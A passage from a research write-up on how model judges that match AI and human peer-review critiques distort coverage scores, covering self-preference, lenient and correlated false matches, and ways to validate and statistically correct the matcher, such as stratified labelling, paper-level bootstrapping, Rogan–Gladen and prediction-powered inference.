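Even a modest difference in false matches can change a ranking. Suppose critics A and B each find 40% of the reference issues, and a judge from A's family recognises 90% of the true finds of both. The judge also wrongly credits A with 20% of the issues it missed, and B with 10%. If c is a critic's true coverage, s the share of true finds that the judge recognises and f the share of missed issues that it wrongly credits, then

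$$\text{measured coverage} = c\,s + (1-c)\,f$$

The two scores are

$$A: 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 48\%$$

$$B: 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 42\%$$

A leads by six points although both critics find 40% of the issues. B would have to find 47.5% to tie. The lead grows on harder tests because critics miss more issues, and the false credits come from missed issues. If both critics found only 10%, A would score 27% and B 18%.

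An ordinary validation study could easily miss this. Across both critics, the judge agrees with the correct answers on 87% of issues, with a kappa of about 0.73. That is high enough for tentative conclusions on Krippendorff's scale, even though A's lead comes entirely from the judge's errors.

The difference looks even smaller for single pairs. If each critic writes eight critiques and errors are independent, a judge that falsely matches about 2.8% of pairs would credit A with 20% of the issues it missed. The corresponding false-match rate for B is 1.3%.

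### A test by authorship

A study of self-preference in matching should compare error rates by author, using human labels as the standard. It could work as follows:

1. Have critics from at least two model families, and some people, review the same papers.
2. Pair their critiques with one set of reference critiques, preferably written by people.
3. Have several people label the pairs under a written match rule, without knowing who wrote the critiques or what the judges decided.
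4. Have judges from the same model families label the same pairs under the same rule.
5. For each judge and each author, calculate the share of non-matching pairs that the judge called the same, and the share of matching pairs that it called different.

The last step adapts Pombal and colleagues' method, using human labels instead of a program. It needs judges from both model families, because one judge's error rates can't separate self-preference from a difference between the critics. For example, critic A may write vaguer critiques, which would lead any judge to make more false matches.

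Write f<sub>JC</sub> for the false-match rate of a judge from family J on critiques by critic C. Self-preference is then

$$D = (f_{AA} - f_{AB}) - (f_{BA} - f_{BB})$$

Here are two possible results, with rates per missed issue as in the example above:

| | A's critiques | B's critiques | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Result 1:** judge from family A | 20% | 10% | |
| judge from family B | 20% | 10% | 0 points |
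| **Result 2:** judge from family A | 20% | 10% | |
| judge from family B | 10% | 20% | 20 points |

In the first result, both judges are more generous to A, so the cause is A's critiques rather than self-preference. A's score is still too high and needs correcting. In the second result, each judge favours its own family. Repeating the calculation with missed matches would show whether judges recognise their own family's true finds more often. In that calculation, self-preference would make D negative.

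The test needs more labels than most validation studies have collected. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 10% for one judge, researchers would need about 200 missed issues per critic. If each issue is paired with eight critiques, that is about 1,600 non-matching pairs per critic. Measuring D would take more because it combines four rates. Pairs from the same paper also tend to share errors, so researchers should calculate confidence intervals by resampling whole papers.

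### Remedies

Every pipeline should hide authorship, which is easy to do by removing model names, signatures and any remark such as "your earlier review". Experiments by Chae and colleagues suggest that such labels can shift a judge's scores even when they are false. But hiding names doesn't change the wording, and Yang and colleagues still found self-preference when the answers were labelled only A and B.

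A further step is to have one model rewrite all the critiques, including the reference critiques, in a single style, so that no critic's wording is more familiar than another's. Rewriting can change the issue, for example by turning "no comparison with X" into "missing baselines", so people should check that a sample of rewritten pairs still has the same correct verdicts. Paraphrasing also can't hide what a critic tends to notice. In the story experiment, where every model used the same sentences, a simple classifier identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The benefit may also be small, since polishing human reviews barely changed the overlap that Gusev measured.

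Asking judges more detailed questions may help with vague critiques. Yang and colleagues had judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models, though most of the benefit came from a 69.9% cut in one of them, LongCat. Similarly, a matcher could be required to quote the words that state the problem in each critique before deciding whether one fix would answer both. This would make it harder for the matcher to fill in details that the critic left out.

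Asking the judge for more reasoning is less promising. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, asking it to explain itself first sometimes increased the bias slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce the bias on their instruction-following test.

Using a judge from a different model family than any of the critics removes the most obvious conflict of interest. The judge must still be accurate, and its developer may have trained it on a critic's outputs. It may also still favour AI text over human text. Giving the judge examples of expert decisions may work better against that bias. When Zhao and colleagues gave their judge relevant examples from the experts' comparisons and drafts, the rank correlation between its ranking and the experts' rose from 0.467 to 0.792.

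Using a panel of judges limits the effect of one judge's bias. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, the panel split on 6.5% of first-round verdicts, and self-preference in one judge could have decided only those. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Koyama and colleagues also reduced the bias by combining judges.

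When the critics come from two families, researchers can also report scores from one judge in each family and average them. If both judges recognised 90% of true finds in the second result above, judge A would score the critics at 48% and 42%, and judge B would score them at 42% and 48%. Each critic averages 45%, which correctly shows a tie but overstates the true coverage of 40%. Averaging only works if the two judges' biases are about equal, and it can't correct a bias against human critics if all the judges prefer AI text.

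## What does lenient matching do to reported results?

A judge can treat every critic alike and still report too many matches for all of them. Coverage is then too high, usually by the most for the critics that write the most.

### A lenient rule and a lenient judge

People use "lenient" to describe both match rules and judges. A match rule is lenient if it deliberately counts partial matches, such as pairing "no comparison with X" with "the standard baselines are missing". A judge is lenient if it makes false matches under a strict rule, for example by calling "no comparison with X" and "no comparison with Y" the same issue when the rule requires a single fix to resolve both.

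A lenient matching rule changes what coverage means, but readers who know the rule can still interpret the result, and another team can apply a stricter rule to the same pairs. A judge that is more lenient than the rule raises coverage by an amount that nobody knows until people label some of the pairs.

In Wu's study of AI reviews of computer architecture papers, the AI reviewers covered 85% of the human comments on average when partial matches counted. For the 576 human comments that counted as hits, the median similarity of the best AI comment was 0.65, exactly the cut-off for "same", and a quarter scored about 0.55 or less. So between a quarter and a half of the hits were only partial, and coverage would be somewhere between about 43% and 64% if only "same" counted. Wu calls the matched comments close paraphrases, which is too generous when so many were partial matches.

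The meaning of "partial" also varies between studies. Wu uses it for "a related angle on the same comment", while Jin's fix test requires that fixing one critique would fully fix the other. Some of Wu's partial hits would be "related" under Jin's rule and would not count.

### Which way do model judges err?

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) measured the leniency of thirteen automatic judges on an easy task: grading nine models' answers to trivia questions against reference answers. People agreed almost perfectly on the grades, so the judges' errors were clear. The team assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P<sub>c</sub>, and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P<sub>+</sub>. A P<sub>+</sub> above 0.5 indicates leniency.

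GPT-4 Turbo had a P<sub>c</sub> of 0.87 and a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.69, so it would accept about 9% of wrong answers (0.13 × 0.69) and reject about 4% of right ones. For Llama-3 70B, the figures would be about 12% and 1%. Most of the other models were lenient too, but JudgeLM 7B was strict, with a P<sub>+</sub> of 0.19.

The judges did worst on underspecified answers, which resemble vague critiques. One question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counted as wrong because it didn't say which Edward, Mary or Elizabeth. GPT-4 Turbo caught only 34% of these answers, compared with 98% of answers that named the wrong person.

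Those models are old, but newer judges have had the same tendency on several tasks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The models judged whether feedback was correct, so their error rates are not false-match rates.

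*SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of exam-style answers. In 60% to 65% of their errors, the best judges accepted a wrong answer. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Most of these judges were lenient overall, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku leaned strict.

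A judge can also be lenient with vague texts and strict with detailed ones. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) describes a judge that graded answers to legal questions. It was strict overall, but it often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as a ministry's. When the official answer was short, it tended to reject answers that gave more detail. A matcher with the same tendencies would accept "the evaluation needs more rigour" as a match and reject a critique that explains the reference issue better than the reference does.

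Researchers can't assume that an unchecked judge is lenient. GPT-4 made more false matches than missed ones in Liang and colleagues' test, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly erred by rating real matches too low in the test by Pereira and colleagues.

### How false matches add up

Suppose a critic writes n critiques, and the judge calls a non-matching pair the same with probability f. If the critic missed a reference issue, all n of its critiques form non-matching pairs with that issue. The judge has to reject every one of them to reach the right result. If its errors are independent, it does so with probability (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>, so the critic gets false credit for the issue with probability

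$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

Now suppose the critic did find the issue, in one of its critiques. The judge recognises that critique with probability s, its sensitivity. If the judge overlooks it, one of the other n − 1 critiques may still produce a false match. With a true coverage of c, the expected result is

$$\text{measured coverage} = c\left[1-(1-s)(1-f)^{n-1}\right] + (1-c)\left[1-(1-f)^n\right]$$

Suppose two critics each find 40% of the issues, and the judge has a false-match rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 90%. If one critic writes 10 critiques and the other writes 30, the first scores about 42% and the second about 53%. The second appears to be 11 points better because it wrote more.

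A false-match rate of 1% is a realistic or even optimistic assumption. If about one pair in thirteen was a true match in Liang and colleagues' test, GPT-4 falsely matched roughly 2% of the non-matching pairs. Their comparison of reviews of different papers gives a rough estimate of how often comments match only because they are generic. With about four comments per review, the 3.91% overlap for ICLR papers corresponds to about 1% of comment pairs, and the 0.43% overlap for Nature-family papers to about 0.1%.

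False matches can distort studies of how many AI reviewers are enough. Wu raised the number of AI reviewers from four to ten, which increased the average number of comments per paper from 38 to 94 and coverage from 72% to 85%. The share of human comments without a match therefore fell from 28% to 15%. A judge with a false-match rate of 1.1% would produce that fall even if the 56 extra comments raised no new human concern. The extra reviewers probably did find some real issues, so the judge's actual rate was probably lower, but the rise in coverage alone can't show how much of it came from real matches.

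Precision has a similar weakness, but this one grows with the number of reference issues. Wu's papers had roughly 34 human comments each. At a false-match rate of 1%, an AI comment with no true counterpart would still match at least one of the 34 about 29% of the time. Jin's papers had about 14 human critiques each, which lowers the chance to 13%. The same AI reviewer could therefore have higher precision on papers with more human comments.

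Some studies limit the effect of review length. Kim and colleagues allowed each AI reviewer at most five critiques, and the average was 4.2. The human reviews averaged 8.8 critiques, so at full length any false matches would have helped the human reviewers more. Liang and colleagues controlled for the number of comments when they compared GPT-4 with a second human reviewer.

### What correlated errors change

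False matches are unlikely to be independent. A vague reference issue such as "the evaluation is weak" tends to get many of them, while a specific one such as "equation 4 has the wrong sign" gets almost none. Coverage counts each issue only once, so false matches raise it less when they are concentrated on a few vague issues than when they are spread across many issues.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) uses a beta-binomial model to describe correlated errors in panels of judges, and the same model works for a list of critiques. Each missed issue gets its own false-match rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean f. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same issue, the probability of false credit becomes

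$$1-\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i}, \qquad \alpha = f\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right), \quad \beta=(1-f)\left(\tfrac{1}{\rho}-1\right)$$

The table uses the same judge as before and a true coverage of 40%. The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration.

| Critiques | Missed issues credited, independent errors | Measured coverage | Missed issues credited, correlation of 0.1 | Measured coverage |
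|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 39% | 4% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 7% | 40% |
| 30 | 26% | 53% | 13% | 44% |
| 94 | 61% | 75% | 20% | 49% |

Even a weak correlation between the judge's errors removes most of the inflation for long reviews. A critic that repeats itself also gains less than the formula for independent errors predicts, because the judge tends to give every version of a remark the same verdict.

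Errors do more harm when they cluster on one critic. If a critic writes vague remarks and the judge falsely matches each one to 3% of the issues the critic missed, ten critiques earn it credit for about 26% of those issues. A more precise critic with a false match rate of 1% would need thirty critiques to get the same credit.

### Jin's comparison of match rules

Jin measured the effect of a lenient rule by keeping the match labels fixed and changing which labels counted as matches. The calculation used 219 links between human and AI critiques from 48 papers. Decisive issues are those that the area chair (the senior reviewer who weighs the reviews) treated as reasons to reject a paper.

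| Matches counted | Coverage of all issues | Coverage of decisive issues |
|---|---|---|
| Exact only | 14.6% | 26.7% |
| Exact and partial | 32.8% | 57.9% |
| Exact, partial and related | 40.8% | 71.5% |

Counting only exact matches cuts coverage by more than half compared with Jin's main rule. Two papers could therefore report 15% and 33% coverage for the same reviews without either judge making a mistake.

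The finding that AI reviewers covered decisive issues better than issues in general holds under all three rules, with the ratio falling only from 1.83 under the strictest to 1.75 under the loosest. Jin pooled the links and did not repeat the calculation for each AI reviewer, so the results can't show whether the ranking of the reviewers would also hold, and Jin doesn't claim that it would.

Counting partial matches could easily change how reviewers rank. Suppose one reviewer matches 20% of the issues exactly and another 5% partially, while a second matches 10% exactly and 25% partially. The first leads by ten percentage points if only exact matches count, and trails by ten if partial matches count too. In other cases the order stays the same. On one rejected paper, an AI reviewer matched all three of the decisive issues that concerned the paper's content, one exactly and two partially, while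 another reviewer matched none, so the first ranks higher under either rule.

A strict rule also needs a more accurate judge. Under the exact-only rule, coverage would rise each time Jin's system mislabelled a partial match as exact and the later checks missed the error, so even 14.6% may be too high.

Rules for comparing severity can also be lenient. In the same analysis, the human and AI critiques had the same severity label in 38.4% of the links. Counting labels one level apart as agreement raises the figure to 66.2% if links where either critique is rated fatal must still match exactly, and to 76.3% without that exception.

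### A "lenient" prompt that lowered the scores

Pereira and colleagues tested balanced, strict and lenient judging prompts on fixed sets of code-review comments from two AI reviewers, both using GPT-5.2. One reviewer reads the code changes once, and the other, Reflexion, repeatedly criticises and revises its own review. Detection is again the share of the 174 known bugs found, and usefulness is the share of a reviewer's comments that the judge did not label as noise.

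| Judge | Prompt | Detection, single pass | Detection, Reflexion | Usefulness, single pass | Usefulness, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | balanced | 26.4% | 32.2% | 81.7% | 89.5% |
| | strict | 25.9% | 32.8% | 38.2% | 50.7% |
| | lenient | 27.0% | 32.2% | 44.0% | 52.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | balanced | 31.0% | 34.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| | strict | 24.7% | 32.2% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| | lenient | 23.6% | 31.6% | 35.4% | 53.0% |
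| DeepSeek V4 Flash | balanced | 29.3% | 32.2% | 77.8% | 80.4% |
| | strict | 21.8% | 30.5% | 41.1% | 51.0% |
| | lenient | 26.4% | 29.3% | 15.4% | 43.8% |

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the single-pass reviewer's detection ranged from 23.6% to 31.0% across prompts, and its usefulness from 35.4% to 99.1%. The lenient prompt gave the lowest value for both. Across all judges and reviewers, it always gave lower usefulness than the balanced prompt, and it gave higher detection only once.

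The wording of the prompts explains much of this. In the balanced prompt, a comment is a hit if it "identifies or relates to" the known bug. The judge may label a comment "noise" only if it is really annoying or unhelpful, and must otherwise call it valid. That instruction pushes doubtful comments into the valid category, which probably explains why GPT-5.4 rated 99% of the comments useful.

The strict prompt replaces "relates to" with a requirement that a hit mention the same defect, edge case, incorrect behaviour or logical flaw. A valid suggestion must be correct and actionable, and speculation without evidence counts as noise.

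The lenient prompt opens by telling the judge to be generous and to give credit to comments that are "meaningfully related or clearly useful". But the judge must then identify the comment's issue and decide whether it matches the known bug, which is a narrower test than whether it relates to the bug. Finally, the judge picks one of three labels that the prompt never defines. A judge that has decided a comment doesn't match the bug may well label it noise, even if the comment makes a good point about something else.

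The prompts differ in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one phrase. With Claude as the judge, detection figures changed by no more than 1.1 points for either reviewer, so the effect of the wording depends on the judge. A prompt's name is a poor guide to how lenient the resulting verdicts are.

The ranking of the two reviewers was more stable than their absolute scores. Reflexion detected more bugs than the single-pass reviewer under every combination of judge and prompt, by 2.9 to 8.7 points. It also always scored higher on usefulness, but the gap varied more. With GPT-5.4, the gap was 0.3 points under the balanced prompt and 17.6 under the lenient one.

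### Merging duplicates

Lenient matching lowers the count when a pipeline counts distinct findings, because each false match merges two issues into one. Suppose a critic writes twelve critiques about eight issues. An accurate matcher gives a count of eight. A lenient one might also merge "no comparison with X" with "no comparison with Y", and "too few datasets" with "too few training runs", which would bring the count down to six. If researchers use the same lenient matcher to compare the critic with a human review, they will overstate the critic's coverage of that review and understate how many distinct issues it found.

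Wu's tool merged an average of 94 comments per paper into 29 clusters, using a similarity cut-off of 0.55. How many of the merged comments were true duplicates depends on that cut-off. The tool then ranks the clusters with the formula

$$\text{score} = \text{number of reviewers} \times \frac{\text{mean severity} + \text{highest severity}}{2}$$

where severity runs from 1 (minor) to 3 (major). A major issue that one reviewer raised scores 3. Two unrelated moderate issues, each from one reviewer, score 2 apiece and rank below it. If the tool wrongly merges them, they score 4 together and move ahead of the major issue.

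Lenient matching also lowers the reported share of new critiques. Kim and colleagues report that 26% of the AI critiques had no human counterpart. Each AI critique was compared with about 25 human ones, so a judge with a false-match rate of 1% per comparison would find a counterpart for about 22% of the truly new critiques. If the judge missed no real matches, the true share of new critiques would be about 33%. The size of this correction depends on GPT-5.4's actual error rate.

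Leaving duplicates in the reference list causes a different problem, because an issue raised by several reviewers counts several times. For example, if three of ten entries raise the same issue and the rest are distinct, the list contains only eight issues. Suppose critic A finds the repeated issue and one other, while critic B finds three of the others. Without merging duplicates, A covers 40% of the list and B covers 30%. After merging, A covers 25% and B covers 37.5%.

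AI critics tend to match issues that several reviewers raise. Liang and colleagues found that, in their Nature-family data, GPT-4 raised 11.39% of the comments made by one human reviewer, 20.67% of those made by two and 31.67% of those made by three or more. They concluded that GPT-4 tends to find the issues people consider major. But part of the increase may come from the matching. An issue raised by three reviewers is worded in three ways, and if matching any of them counts, there are three chances to match. If each chance were independent and had an 11.39% probability of success, at least one would succeed 21.5% of the time with two chances and 30.4% with three, close to the reported figures.

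Kim and colleagues measured an overlap of 21.0% between AI reviewers and 3.1% between human reviewers. A reference list pooled from AI reviewers would therefore contain many more duplicates than one pooled from human reviewers, and its length would depend more on the matcher.

### When rankings survive and when they reverse

Leniency doesn't change the expected ranking of critics if they all write the same number of critiques, the judge makes errors at the same rates for all of them, and it credits a larger share of found issues than of missed ones. But leniency does shrink the gaps between their scores, which makes it easier for chance to reverse a close ranking. With the judge from the earlier example, a true difference of 10 points becomes about 8 points when critics write 10 critiques each, and less than 7 when they write 30.

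*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that a judge's errors make low true rates look higher and high ones look lower. In this example, errors raise measured coverage when true coverage is below about 51% with 10 critiques, or 78% with 30, and lower it above those levels. Most published coverage figures are low enough for false matches to inflate them.

Thakur and colleagues found that inaccurate judges can still rank models well. A program that only checks whether the reference answer appears in a response had modest agreement with people on single answers (0.64 on a chance-corrected scale). Yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking. Its errors were similar for all the models. But each model gave only one answer per question, whereas an AI reviewer can gain by raising more issues unless the researchers limit the number.

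Suppose critic A truly covers 45% of the issues with 10 critiques, and critic B covers 40% with 30. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, A leads in measured coverage by 41% to 38%, but at 1%, B leads by 53% to 46%. The order reverses between 0.3% and 0.4%, a rate too low to measure well with a validation sample of a few hundred pairs.

Longer reviews could more easily explain a small gain in coverage than a large one. In Jin's study, one AI reviewer wrote about five critiques per rejected paper when it ran on GPT-4o and covered 25% of the human issues. On Claude Opus, it wrote about ten and covered 44%. If errors were independent, nearly 6% of pairs would have to be false matches to explain that whole gain, so most of it is probably real. For Wu's gain, 1.1% would have been enough.

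Jin also recalculated the coverage of decisive issues using only each reviewer's most severe critiques, to compare long and short reviews fairly. With up to fifteen critiques each, the reviewer on Claude Opus covered 68% of the decisive issues, compared with 38% for a different reviewer on GPT-4o that wrote about half as many critiques. With three critiques each, the figures were 35% and 33%. In another pair, the ranking reversed: a multi-agent system that wrote about ten critiques per paper led a reviewer that wrote five by 28% to 26% at a limit of fifteen, but trailed it by 16% to 20% at a limit of three. These differences are small for a sample of 24 rejected papers, and the longer reviews' extra matches may be valid, but someone who reads only the top few critiques would prefer the shorter review in the second pair.

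Changing the judge can reverse a close ranking even when the comments and the prompt stay the same. Pereira and colleagues compared Reflexion reviewers based on GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 scored higher with Claude as the judge (32.2% to 28.2%), but GPT-5-mini scored higher with GPT-5.4 as the judge (37.4% to 34.5%) and also with DeepSeek. The confidence intervals overlap under every judge, so we can't tell from these results which reviewer is better. Under all three judges, both reviewers were credited with detecting at least three times as many bugs as Gemini Code Assist, which scored between 7.5% and 8.6%.

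## How should a matcher be checked and its errors corrected?

A matcher with a respectable kappa can still overstate a critic's coverage by ten points. Researchers can measure this error by having people label a sample of pairs, then use the labels to correct the coverage estimate.

### The steps in order

1. Write the match rule, with worked examples of hard cases such as critiques that differ in scope. Try it on a few dozen pairs, rewrite it where people find gaps, and then set those pairs aside.
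2. Have at least two people code new pairs separately, without seeing the model's verdicts, the critics' names or each other's answers.
3. Calculate how well the coders agree. Only then should they discuss their disagreements and settle the ones they can. Keep the original labels.
4. Tune the model's prompt on a different set of labelled pairs. Then freeze everything that could change a verdict, including the model version, the cut-off and the way the pipeline splits reviews.
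5. Run the frozen matcher on the pairs from step 2. If the result is poor and the researchers change the prompt, they need new pairs for the next test.

In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) did something similar for a model that splits Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues. Two experts with doctorates in tax law wrote guidelines together while working on one set of judgments. They then both labelled 20 other judgments independently, and each labelled 15 more, all from a random sample of the 328,605 that the model had processed. The team reports how well the experts agreed with each other and with the model, so readers can see what level of agreement is realistic.

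*Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims made in peer reviews, used GPT-5-mini to decide whether pairs of claims express the same proposition. To check these verdicts, one annotator who had not worked on the system judged 150 random pairs without seeing them, and agreed with the model on 89.3%. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell whether a second person would have agreed with the annotator more often than the model did.

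Step 4 is easy to break without noticing. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) counts it as cheating even to glance at the disagreements and adjust the prompt. After such a change, the judge fits the labelled items better than the rest, so any correction based on those items will be too small.

Running a matcher on critiques of different papers, as Liang and colleagues did, exposes false matches without any labels. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) ran a similar check on a matcher that links complaints about a text to marked errors in it. The matcher accepted 0 of 298 mismatched pairs on one dataset and 3 of 300 on another.

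### Which pairs should people label?

If 2% of pairs match, 300 random pairs contain about six matches. A matcher that finds five of the six has an estimated sensitivity of 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 97%. That interval is too wide to be useful, so people should label more of the pairs that are likely to match.

Suppose researchers have 10,000 pairs and can label only 300. They divide the pairs into predicted matches, near misses (pairs the model classified as different despite their similar content), and all the others. They label 100 random pairs from each group.

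| Group | Pairs | Labelled | True matches among them | Pairs each label stands for | Estimated true matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted matches | 200 | 100 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Near misses | 2,000 | 100 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| All others | 7,800 | 100 | 0 | 78 | 0 |

The model found an estimated 160 of 200 true matches, a sensitivity of 80%. It also made about 40 false matches among 9,800 non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.4%. Counting the 300 labels equally instead of weighting them would wrongly give a sensitivity of 98% and a false-match rate of 9%.

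The last group is the weak point of this design. If just one labelled pair there had been a match, it would have represented 78 matches, and the estimated sensitivity would have fallen from 80% to 58%. Researchers can reduce this risk by defining near misses broadly or by labelling more pairs from that group.

*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) used a similar design to check a model that judges whether captions fit images. People labelled 40 pairs for each combination of five similarity levels and two model verdicts. After weighting, the model's precision was 86.9% (95% interval 82.0% to 91.3%) and its recall was 93.2%.

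Samples deliberately filled with difficult cases can be very misleading if the results aren't weighted. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For one type of prompt, the scorer's precision was 66.7% in a sample rich in hard cases and 95.8% in a balanced one. The reference labels came from another language model, so these figures measure agreement between models, but the same sampling problem would arise with human labels.

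### Confidence intervals when pairs share a paper

It is better to spread a sample of labeled pairs over many papers than to take them all from a few, because pairs from one paper tend to share errors. If errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.05, then 300 pairs spread over ten papers carry about as much information as 122 independent pairs, while 300 pairs spread over a hundred papers carry about as much as 273.

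The usual way to calculate an interval is to bootstrap whole papers:

1. Draw papers at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every pair and label from each drawn paper, along with its weight.
3. Recalculate the error rates, the coverage and any correction.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

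*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) resamples papers in this way to compute intervals for the share of inserted errors that AI reviewers detect. When two critics review the same papers, each draw of a paper should include both critics' reviews of it, so that differences in difficulty between papers cancel out.

The bootstrap is less reliable with few papers. In a test by Arawjo with 20 items, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 88% of the time. An interval from 20 papers is probably too narrow as well.

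### The Rogan–Gladen correction

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for imperfect medical screening tests. It works for any yes-or-no measurement with known error rates, including coverage.

For coverage, the matcher is checked on each reference issue. Sensitivity is the share of issues the critic actually raised that the matcher counts as covered, and specificity is the share of issues the critic missed that the matcher counts as missed. To measure them, a person reads an issue alongside all of the critic's critiques and decides whether any critique raises that issue.

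Write c for true coverage, p for observed coverage, Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity. The earlier formula for measured coverage then becomes

$$p = c\,Se + (1-c)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms that contain c gives

$$p = c\,(Se + Sp - 1) + 1 - Sp$$

and therefore

$$c = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Take the earlier critic with 30 critiques, whose observed coverage was 52.6%. At the level of issues, the matcher's sensitivity for this critic is 92.5% and its specificity is 74%, so

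$$c = \frac{0.526 + 0.74 - 1}{0.925 + 0.74 - 1} = \frac{0.266}{0.665} = 40\%$$

The corrected figure is less certain than the raw one because the error rates are themselves estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(c) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-c)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + c^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of issues that only the matcher has judged, and m<sub>0</sub> and m<sub>1</sub> are the numbers of missed and covered issues that people have labelled. With 500 unlabelled issues and 200 labelled ones, of which 80 are covered, the 95% interval is about 30% to 50%. It would be wider if the issues came from only a few papers.

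### When the correction fails

The formula needs error rates for issues, but it is easy to use the rates for pairs by mistake. In the example, the matcher's sensitivity for a single pair is 90% and its specificity is 99%. With those rates, the formula gives a coverage of 58%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 52.6%.

The correction also becomes unstable when few pairs match. Kim and colleagues, who applied it to critique matching, estimated a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8% from 164 labelled pairs. Those percentages are consistent only with three false matches among 94 non-matching pairs or two among 63, so the true false-match rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 9% or more. If a judge with the estimated rates called 3% of pairs the same, the corrected share of matching pairs would be slightly below zero. If its false-match rate were 1% instead, the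 corrected share would be a little over 2%. The team's intervals account for this uncertainty because their bootstrap resamples both error rates along with the papers.

Applying one set of error rates to every critic causes the most serious failures. The other critic in that example also found 40% of the issues, but its observed coverage was 42.1%. Because it wrote only 10 critiques, the matcher's specificity for it was about 90%. Correcting its score with the longer critic's rates gives 24%. The shared correction therefore widens the gap between two equally good critics from 10.5 points to 16.

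*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this problem in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers poorly and Qwen's better. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3, so the correction made the wrong ranking look more certain.

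Fiedler recommends calculating the judge's Se + Sp − 1 (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) separately for each system. A value near zero means the judge barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and a clear difference between systems means they should not share a correction. This check can miss errors. On mathematics questions, it found no clear problem and the two models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model.

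In a matching study, the test by authorship described earlier would give separate rates for each critic. These rates may differ between critics. In the *Peerify* check, the annotator's agreement with the judge ranged from 84% to 94% depending on which of three models had written the claims, though with 50 pairs per model, that difference could be chance.

Estimating separate error rates for each type of prompt takes many labels. Crayton estimated them from 48 responses per type and used them to correct a difference of 11.3 points between two types. The corrected difference was 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. Labelling the compared responses directly gave 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. When a study's main result is a difference between two critics, it may be better to use the labels for that comparison than for estimating general error rates.

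### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, estimates the matcher's average error without separating false matches from missed ones. People label a random sample of issues, and researchers subtract the matcher's average error on that sample from its result on the rest.

Suppose people find that the longer critic covered 81 of 200 labelled issues (40.5%), while the matcher counts 106 (53%). The matcher's estimate is 12.5 points too high. Its estimate for the 500 unlabelled issues is 52.6%, and subtracting 12.5 points gives a corrected coverage of 40.1%.

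A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the matcher gets:

$$\text{coverage} = h + \lambda\,(j_{\text{rest}} - j_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here h is the coverage according to people on the labelled issues, and the two j terms are the matcher's coverage on the unlabelled and labelled issues. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. PPI++ sets λ to the value that minimises the variance, about 0.46 in this example, which gives an estimate of 40.3%.

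The gain depends on how closely the matcher's verdicts follow the human ones. With N<sub>lab</sub> labelled issues out of N in total, and a correlation of ρ between human labels and verdicts, the labels are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{N}\right)}$$

human labels. In the example ρ² is 0.43, so the 200 labels do the work of about 287. Arawjo considers a model judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and useless below about 0.2, and advises at least 30 human labels for each system. For coverage, that means 30 issues per critic. Thirty random pairs would usually contain no match or just one.

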